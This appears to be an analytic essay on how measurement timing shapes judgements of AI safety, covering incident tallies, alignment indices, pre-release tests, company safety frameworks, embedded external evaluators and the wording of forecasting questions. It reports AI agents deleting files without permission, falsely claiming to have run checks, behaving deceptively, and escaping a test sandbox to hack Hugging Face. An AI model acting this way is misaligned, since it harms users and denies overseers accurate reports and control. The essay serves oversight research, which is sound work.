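Better searching can raise the count of security incidents without any change in the models. Anthropic found that its first scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. They revealed a fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 during a test of an early Claude Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs, which should uncover more cases and could make a safer period look worse than an earlier one.

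Differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Of the 24, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany its models, and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. The imbalance probably reflects how much each company published.

### Arena's Alignment Index

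A measure with a known number of sessions avoids some of these problems. On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models on 90,000 sessions in which people used AI agents for their own tasks. It tracks failures such as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Arena found that newer generations did better, but even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had never performed.

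The main advantage over a launch test is that users chose the tasks. Test designers have to think of a failure before they can look for it, and OpenAI had not tested for sycophancy in April 2025. Real sessions can contain mistakes that nobody anticipated, although the index counts only those that fit its definitions.

Split evenly, the sample would give each model only about 3,300 sessions. If two models had measured failure rates of 1.0% and 1.3%, the gap would be only slightly larger than its standard error. By the rule of three, a model with no failures of a particular kind in 3,300 sessions could still have a failure rate of 0.09%, or 900 failures a day across a million daily sessions.

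The scores also cover different periods for different models. Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol all joined Arena's agent leaderboard in the two weeks before the index appeared, so their scores probably come from their first weeks in use, while older models' scores may draw on months of sessions. If users' tasks changed over the summer, that change could account for part of the improvement between generations.

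Another weakness is the marking. Reading 90,000 sessions by hand is hardly possible, so the index almost certainly relies on AI judges. A week before the launch, Arena itself reported that such judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. People who use agents on a public website may also avoid giving them access to anything valuable, which would make the index better evidence about everyday unreliability than about rare and serious harm.

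### The last chance to stop a release

Unlike these later measurements, a test before release can prevent a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing, having planned to release it in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards on alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

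The release decision required a definite result before a set date. An average over six months of public use would have been better evidence about the model's behaviour, but collecting it would have meant releasing the model before deciding whether to release it. The two possible errors also have different consequences, since wrongly failing a model delays it by some weeks, while wrongly passing one can expose millions of people to it at once.

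The case shows why a result has to name the exact model. GPT-6.1 Sol, from the same generation as GPT-6.1 Astra, was on the market by then and among the best on Arena's Alignment Index. The public never used Astra, so the case does not show how accurate the test was.

Whether a company can reverse a release depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw it later, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. Withdrawal ends the exposure but doesn't undo harm already done. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can keep a copy. The 15 models in Arena's safety ranking were released this way, so the test before release was the last chance to withhold them. The December results came too late to keep MiniMax M3.1 Flash from people with dangerous requests.

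### Danger before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that most safety effort should not be focused on the launch. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. METR named three ways this could happen.

1. Somebody steals the model. A test before release does little to prevent this.
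2. Employees misuse it. If they can use the model before the test, the result comes too late.
3. The model pursues goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. This could happen during internal use or even during training.

METR therefore recommends testing for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before a model is widely used within the company. It also wants companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, protect the weights, monitor internal use, and disclose how they make these decisions. Training a model is harder to undo than releasing it on the company's own servers, because a stored model can still be stolen even if nobody uses it.

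When METR made this argument, it was mostly about possible dangers. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cybersecurity agency, states that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental one. The test itself caused the harm, and a rule based only on whether each model had passed its tests by launch day would not have counted the breach against the unreleased model.

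The wallet case and Anthropic's fourth incident also happened during testing, so they are weak evidence that tests fail to predict behaviour after release. They do strongly support METR's point that a company has to control a model before anyone knows whether it will pass its tests.

METR wants companies to keep testing models before release. It calls such testing "likely a necessary measure" that cannot ensure safety on its own, and agrees that it can prevent harm by outside users, such as cybercrime. Earlier checks can also lead a company to pause, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it halted an internal deployment to build new safeguards. The blog thezvi praised that decision but warned that such controls do not fix a misaligned model. METR has since tested unreleased models inside AI companies. In *Landmark new METR report*, Wiblin describes this work as an attempt to measure the danger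 while the models are still secret.

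## Company safety commitments judged on a date

A company's promises mainly determine whether it tests its models as early as METR recommends, and the form of a promise determines when outsiders can check it. Some set a deadline for publishing a document, and anyone can check on that day whether the company met it. Others require a test when a model reaches a trigger, such as a certain amount of training, and often only the company knows when that happens. A third party may also grade companies on the evidence available by a cut-off date.

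### When the frameworks require a test

The first company frameworks tied testing to effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for more efficient methods. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required them after every doubling. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and every three months of further tuning. A developer that increased effective compute by a factor of 100 would have reached six test points under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

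All three companies later dropped these multiples. The table lists their later rules and those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Framework | When it requires an assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before releasing a frontier model, before using a much more capable agent even internally, and after a significant change in how people can use a model |
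| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities |
| EU code, July 2025 | Before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests during development at points the company defines, and an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models |

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of tests three days late. A strict check on the due date would have counted this as a broken promise, although three days probably made no difference to safety. Anthropic then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) replaced the whole scheme with version 3.0. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance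 research centre GovAI, the company now publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months.

A fixed schedule has the advantage of requiring an assessment even when the company launches nothing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also discusses unreleased models, which a test tied to public release would miss. But each report covers only the models that exist on its coverage date, and more can change between reports when progress speeds up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. If so, they now improve about as much in six months as they used to in a year. A trigger based on capability or effective compute would have brought the tests forward automatically.

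Under the EU code, a company must update its report on a model every six months, or sooner if it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds. It can skip a six-monthly update if the model and its use have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. Serious incidents have separate deadlines, ranging from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

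Testing at release continues alongside the periodic reports. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models before launch. For GPT-5, the tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

It can be unclear when a model has been released. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the safety tests, on 16 April. The card was three weeks late if an experimental version counts as a release, and on time if it doesn't.

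### Rules that changed before the trigger

A company that writes its own rules can change them shortly before its compliance is judged. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the third level on its scale of precautions, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. On 22 May, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Anyone checking that day whether Anthropic met its own standard would have used a more lenient text than the one in force at the start of the month.

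A version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from about that time allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds, or if it had passed one and the required safeguards were in place. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to pursuing certain goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap if a model reaches the threshold for automating AI research. GovAI notes that Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious but achievable" and makes clear that they are not hard commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that this leaves only soft commitments and aspirations, and that Anthropic itself decides whether its safety argument is good enough.

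Some roadmap goals are still easy to check. In February 2026 Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 for an automated system that finds ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. The goal was in effect an any-time rule with a defined comparison, though Anthropic judged the result itself.

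The threshold for automated AI research is harder to pin down. Anthropic's August report, which covered the company's models as of 15 July, lists a change to this threshold since the previous report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the coverage date. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

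A forecasting question about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by the end of July would need to specify the version of the policy and who decides. The date of the company's announcement would be a poor substitute, since it depends partly on when the company reaches a conclusion.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such step publicly, so outsiders would at least know that the standard had changed.

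### The Seoul deadline

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Four more companies joined later. Each framework had to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level.

METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The other eight signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

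The deadline probably prompted some companies to publish, since several frameworks appeared in the last two weeks before the summit. A promise without a date might have produced fewer. But a yes-or-no check could only establish that a document existed. xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied to models not yet in development, and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that second deadline and published the revision in August, after launching Grok 4.

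The twelve documents varied widely in quality, so "published a framework" covers very different levels of commitment. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues later scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, with results from 8% to 35%. These criteria are stricter than anything the companies had agreed to in Seoul, so a low score does not mean that a company broke its promise.

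### A grade with a cut-off date

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade what companies do. In the edition of 3 December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or D−.

The experts used evidence up to 8 November. In the 25 days between the cut-off and publication, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, xAI released Grok 4.1, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The grades did not cover these models. They could still be right, because much of the index concerns policies and governance, which change more slowly than models. But Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy less than three months after the index appeared, so part of the policy evidence also went out of date quickly.

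An earlier survey for the index had the same problem. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), from July of that year, OpenAI said the outside testers of o3 had included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and government institutes in the US and the UK. They had received early versions as well as the final candidates for release. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, and a reader of the survey could not assume that GPT-5 had been tested in the same way.

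A grade can also seem to conflict with the grader's later view. Anthropic shared the top grade in December 2025, but by November 2026 the institute was condemning it for racing towards AI that can build its own successors, according to Techkoll. The grade compared companies on many indicators at one date, while the criticism was about one activity. Publishing a separate date for each indicator would help readers see which parts of an old grade still apply.

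### Banks at the end of the quarter

Bank regulation offers better evidence of what happens when everyone knows the measurement date. A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, so a bank can improve the ratio by briefly reducing its exposures. The easiest way is to cut back on repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities, because many repos last only a day.

Regulators in the euro area and Switzerland traditionally used the figure at the end of the quarter. In a 2015 working paper for the US Office of Financial Research, Benjamin Munyan studied daily data on the tri-party repo market, in which a third party handles the securities. He found that banks from outside the US withdrew an average of $170 billion from it at each quarter end, about a tenth of the market. This was more than twice the fall during the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the borrowing came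 back soon afterwards.

US banks have to average their balance-sheet assets over every day of the quarter. In 2017 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a quarter-end drop among European dealers but no similar pattern among American ones. This is because a bank that shrinks by 10% for the last three days of a 90-day quarter reports a 10% fall under a snapshot rule but only a 0.3% fall under an averaging rule.

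European and American banks differ in other ways, so this comparison alone leaves some doubt, but evidence from a second rule removes much of it. The extra capital that the largest US banks must hold depends on a score that measures how much damage their failure would cause, and regulators calculated several parts of this score from year-end figures. Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende, three economists at the Federal Reserve, found that these banks lowered their scores in the fourth quarter, mainly by cutting their derivatives contracts. So the same banks that had little reason to adjust an averaged ratio did adjust a score based partly on a single day's figures. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed using averages for these figures too.

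An AI company could similarly tighten its monitoring for a few weeks before an inspection, although there is no documented case of this. Averaging, the remedy used for banks, is harder to apply to AI companies because it requires a number that can be recorded every day, such as a bank's total assets. An AI company could record what share of its internal agent runs it monitors, or how long serious alerts wait for human review, but most commitments in the frameworks have no such number.

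### One date or a whole period in a security audit

Security auditors can check conduct that does not reduce to a daily number. SOC 2 reports, developed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, cover how a company protects its customers' data and come in two versions.

- In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls were suitably designed and in place on one date.
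- In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months, and lists the exceptions.

Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks on, say, 30 June that a suitable procedure exists. For a Type II report, the auditor picks a sample of people who left during the year and looks up when each account was closed. Even so, if one account in ten stayed open too long, a random sample of 25 would contain no late closures about 7% of the time.

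A Type II report takes longer and costs more, and a new company cannot get one until it has a record to examine. It also covers only a past period, so customers who need assurance about the months since then often get only a "bridge letter", in which the company itself states that nothing important has changed.

The Seoul deadline required even less than a Type I report, because nobody had to give an opinion on the frameworks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is closer to a Type II report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR chose the window independently of any launch and intends to repeat the assessment periodically. But a month is short by the standards of a security audit, and AI evaluators have no agreed list of controls to test.

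### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to more continuous checks by outside evaluators, who would have "ongoing, employee-like access", verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. The behaviour behind OpenAI's Hugging Face breach arose well before any final version existed, so testing that version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which an evaluator cannot assess by testing a model from outside.

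Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six members of the METR team have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that bank regulators place inside the largest banks.

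OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares the arrangements whose public terms are most detailed, including a METR study at Anthropic that began in August.

| Evaluator and host | Time | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, research study | 12 August to 29 October | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
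| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Since October, intended to be ongoing | Models, safety practices and incidents | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some information from staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

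At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and plans a second test of its monitoring. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

All of these arrangements cover a period, which makes them harder to prepare for than a test on one day, but companies still know the dates in advance, as banks do. Access to records from before the evaluators arrived is a partial safeguard. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* include a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and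 what OpenAI refused.

#### Access that falls short of the pledge

Several researchers think OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the evaluators' access is narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seem to have permission to talk to employees. If someone not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

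OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time. The lack of standards is a fair point, but it does not explain why the terms fall short of the pledge. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the evaluators are well chosen, but concludes that Altman's commitment is still unmet.

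The approved list matters because employees can point evaluators to problems the evaluators would not think to look for. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

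#### Secrecy

METR's study at Anthropic is the first real example of what these publication terms produce. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The public estimate is quite uncertain even before accounting for the redactions. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. An outside reader cannot tell how far the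 redacted evidence should narrow this range.

A committee of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted report, and on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused to supply it (White, 2026). She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The commercial reason for withholding the text is plausible, and faster progress by rivals could itself be dangerous. But that reason would apply less strongly to a parliamentary committee reading in confidence than to the public.

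Under OpenAI's terms, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, which is an intermediate step. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because these models can cause harm before any release test and the public will see Transluce's results only for models already on sale.

#### Cost and staffing

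Bot Mutiny estimates that METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR's team held about 15 interviews. Apollo's six people at OpenAI would do about two years of one person's work if they were all full-time. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the role Amodei described.

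*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years under their arrangement, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture is also the largest customer for Claude Code. Anthropic agrees that the money should come from a common pool or from governments, and says it is paying only because neither source exists yet.

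#### Independence

Unpaid evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. METR took no payment for its study, only free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce accepts only computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company they assess.

Gyges also objects to METR's non-financial ties to AI companies. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of these METR staff. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

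In one change that limits its own discretion, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to approve its choice of external reviewers for Risk Reports. The trust can also request a review. This applies from version 3.2 of the policy, dated 29 April 2026, but Anthropic could change that version as it did earlier ones.

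METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it cannot be critical. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR reported that the company's July models might already have crossed a warning threshold, and that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence on its pace of research. Gyges's point about authority still holds, because METR could not require Anthropic to act on those findings.

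## Choosing a time rule and writing it down

The right time rule depends on what the claim is about. A snapshot suits a legal deadline, because compliance depends on what was in place on that day. An any-time rule suits a first achievement, such as a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, because a later failure doesn't undo it. The two rules are easy to confuse. A company that publishes a safety framework in January and withdraws it on 5 February has kept a promise to publish one before 10 February, but it has no framework in force on that date.

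Being the leading company is an ongoing condition, so a persistence or average rule fits it better. A claim about the safety of a system in use needs a failure rate, which is the share of sessions over a stated period in which the system fails. This is an average rule that counts each session as 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't.

| Rule | Suits | Error it removes | Error it adds | Cost |
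|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Legal deadlines, release decisions | Out-of-date values | A chance lead or a brief push can decide the result | One reading |
| Any-time | First achievements | Missing a success that somebody has since overtaken | More chances for a lucky result | A watch over the whole period, though the claim can settle early |
| Persistence | Undisputed leadership | Brief and accidental leads | Often no winner, and one bad day restarts the count | A record without gaps |
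| Average | Leadership over a period, failure rates in use | Brief pushes and faults | Old values hide a recent change | Many readings and a rule for missing days |
| Random-time | Conduct that a company could tidy up for an inspection | Preparation for a known date | The draw may pick an untypical day | A lottery that others can check |

### The case for a snapshot

A snapshot takes little time to check. Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Thirty daily readings at one minute each would exceed that limit, unless somebody writes a program to collect them.

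A snapshot is also easy to check later, because one archived copy of the page is enough. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether a US government department had listed any road-safety grants on its website in the last eleven weeks of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro relied on the current page's "last updated" date. With some prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 found copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Checking a 30-day average requires a copy from each of the thirty days, and the archive may not have saved the page every day.

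Finally, a published number leaves little to argue about. On Polymarket, someone proposes a result, and others can dispute it by putting up money. If the disputes continue, holders of the UMA cryptocurrency vote, which takes 48 to 96 hours according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). In *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) studied 802,863 Polymarket contracts and found a dispute in 0.31% of those with a usable record.

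| What decides the contract | Share disputed |
|---|---|
| Automatic price feed | 0.08% |
| Official sports result | 0.15% |
| Financial data service | 0.26% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Whether somebody mentions a keyword | 1.64% |
| Entertainment-industry sources, such as box-office trackers | 3.79% |

The first and last rows are based on about 3 and 18 disputes, so the comparison between sports results and contracts without a source is more reliable. Contracts on daily temperatures had an above-average dispute rate of 0.39%, even though their results are numerical.

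A low dispute rate is good evidence that people agree on how to apply a rule, but weak evidence that the rule fits the claim. For example, people can agree on which model was one point ahead at noon even if that lead was due to chance.

### What a window costs

If a window ends on 31 December, the result is available that day but mostly describes earlier weeks. Centring it on 31 December describes the end of the year better but delays the result until January.

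An average also dilutes a sudden improvement. Suppose company X trails by 7 points for the first 24 days of December, then launches a model that leads by 20. Its average lead for the month is

(24 × (−7) + 7 × 20) / 31 = −0.9 points,

so X loses although it is far ahead when the year ends.

Missing days can change the winner. If X leads by 1 point on 28 days and the leaderboard is offline on the other three, X wins on the available readings. But if a rival was 12 points ahead on the missing days, X actually trailed by an average of about 0.3 points over all 31 days.

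A window can also reward sustained manipulation, such as dishonest votes cast before it opens. A company with enough money could keep a special version of its model running for the whole month.

A rule that uses a window still depends on the window's start and end dates. These dates matter less for an average than for a persistence rule, since moving a 31-day window by one day replaces only 1/31 of the readings. For example, a model that leads from 25 December to 3 January would not meet a requirement to lead for ten days in December, because only seven of its ten days fall in that month.

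### A sale before the deadline and a filing after it

An any-time rule needs to distinguish the date of an event from the date people learn of it. A Polymarket contract on Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of Bitcoin, did not do this clearly. It would pay out if Strategy sold any Bitcoin by 11:59 PM Eastern time on 31 May 2026. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June.

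Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that trades cryptocurrency, describes what followed. The price of "Yes" jumped from 10 cents to about 80. At 1:00 PM Polymarket posted a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the price fell below 1 cent. Traders twice disputed the proposed result of "No", but it became final. Trading on the contract totaled about $301 million. Contracts in the same series that ended on 30 June and 31 December resolved to "Yes" without a dispute.

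Galaxy argues that the note changed the rules after people had placed their bets. Galaxy held "Yes" shares, so it had a financial interest, but Protos also reads the original rules as referring to the date of the sale (*Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*, 2026). Supporters of "No" replied that nobody could have confirmed the sale by the deadline. The original wording favours "Yes", but it set no limit on how late the evidence could arrive.

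Galaxy proposes labeling every contract as event-based or confirmation-based when it opens. An event-based contract also needs a second date, for example "sold by 31 May, with evidence published by 30 June". The same applies to benchmark records, because a company may run a test weeks before it publishes the score. Settlement comes even later, so *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the contract's rule.

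Wording about versions can cause similar trouble. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Will DeepSeek V4 be released on or prior to April 24, 2026?*, preview releases counted only if DeepSeek positioned them as its new flagship. On 24 April the company released what Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) called "preview versions of a new flagship" model. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reported three rounds of disputes. In the last trades listed, "Yes" cost 99.9 cents, so traders had come to expect the preview to count.

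### How often questions fail

Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and later resolve them. A human expert checked 100 and found that 3 should be annulled. From this the team estimates an annulment rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%), compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The comparison is rough because the interval includes 8% and the AI-written questions lasted only about three months, which left less time for problems to arise.

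All three annulled questions lacked data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one set of figures, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures needed for the other two. The writer therefore has to check that a source publishes the exact number in the question and will do so in time. The expert needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with help from AI.

The rates on Polymarket look much lower, partly because most of its contracts are copies. About 83% of the contracts that Mahrous and Di Pietro studied had the same wording as at least one other contract, apart from details such as months and numbers. The rate also depends on whether one counts contracts or proposed results, because a contract can have more than one proposal. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed results, or 1.0%.

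Researchers disagree about how much better wording would help. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket contracts, half of them disputed. The best model was 57% accurate at telling which were disputed, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports. But Mahrous and Di Pietro compared disputed contracts with similar undisputed ones and found that each extra school grade of reading difficulty raised the odds of a dispute by 23%.

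Both results can be true. Wording can affect the average risk even if it doesn't predict which contract will cause trouble, and an unclear clause may do no harm until something unexpected makes it matter. For example, the clause about DeepSeek's previews mattered only because DeepSeek released one.

### What the published guides recommend

Metaculus recommends defining terms, naming a reliable source, planning for what happens if that source disappears, and stating the date or period in the question itself. Bosse and colleagues add several useful details in their instructions to their agents.

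- Give a start date as well as an end date, so that it is clear which events count.
- State the time zone, and specify whether a threshold means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%".
- Check that the exact column or section exists on the source's page, and whether its method has changed recently.
- Ask whether ten people who read the question and the source would agree on the answer.

Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* raises the further choice of whether a question is about what the source reports or what is true. The default is what is true, unless the question's author specifies otherwise. Protos describes a contract on US government spending cuts that depended on a tracking website. The site's total was above the contract's threshold but rested on false claims. Leaderboards present the same choice when someone finds a calculation error after the check time.

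A criterion also needs somebody to settle disputes. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on cultured meat whose terms, such as "restaurant", were still unclear near the end of 2021, so the parties had to find an arbiter. Agreeing on an arbiter is easier before either side knows which reading of the terms it will need. The arbiter should have no stake in the result. Galaxy cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found that a voter had a financial interest in about one in five Polymarket disputes.

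Leaving everything to the platform has drawbacks too. According to Steptoe, a US law firm, Kalshi and Polymarket differed in how they settled contracts on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the 2026 Super Bowl, where she danced without a microphone. Polymarket settled on "Yes". Kalshi used its discretion to pay 26 cents for "Yes" and 74 cents for "No", and one trader complained to the regulator. Steptoe advises platforms to limit such discretion and to test their rules on borderline cases before trading starts.

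Rule changes also need a limit. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications on Polymarket. In 83% of the cases he could match to a timeline, the clarification came after the system had registered the question but before anyone proposed a result.

More detail helps only up to a point. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* points out that many people would not write questions at all if they had to be as precise as Metaculus requires. Long rules are also harder to read, though short sentences and a table can keep a detailed criterion readable.

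### Rewriting "company X has the best model at the end of the year"

The old wording here follows a contract reproduced by Accrue, with the date moved forward one year. The winner is the company whose model has the highest Arena score, with style control on, at noon Eastern time on 31 December 2026. Alphabetical order breaks ties.

A version for standing leadership could read as follows.

| Term | New wording |
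|---|---|
| Claim | Company X has a clear lead in Arena's text ranking at the end of 2026. |
| Source and version | Arena's text leaderboard, overall category, style control on. |
| Quantity | The score of X's best eligible model minus that of the best eligible model from any other company. |
| Window | The mean of daily readings at 17:00 UTC from 18 to 31 December 2026. |
| Minimum data | A model is eligible on days when Arena shows at least 10,000 votes for it and no "AutoEval" or "preliminary" label. |
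| Margin for a tie | X needs a mean lead of at least 10 points. If no company has one, the answer is "no clear leader". |
| Outages | Leave out days without a reading. With fewer than seven readings, the question is void. |
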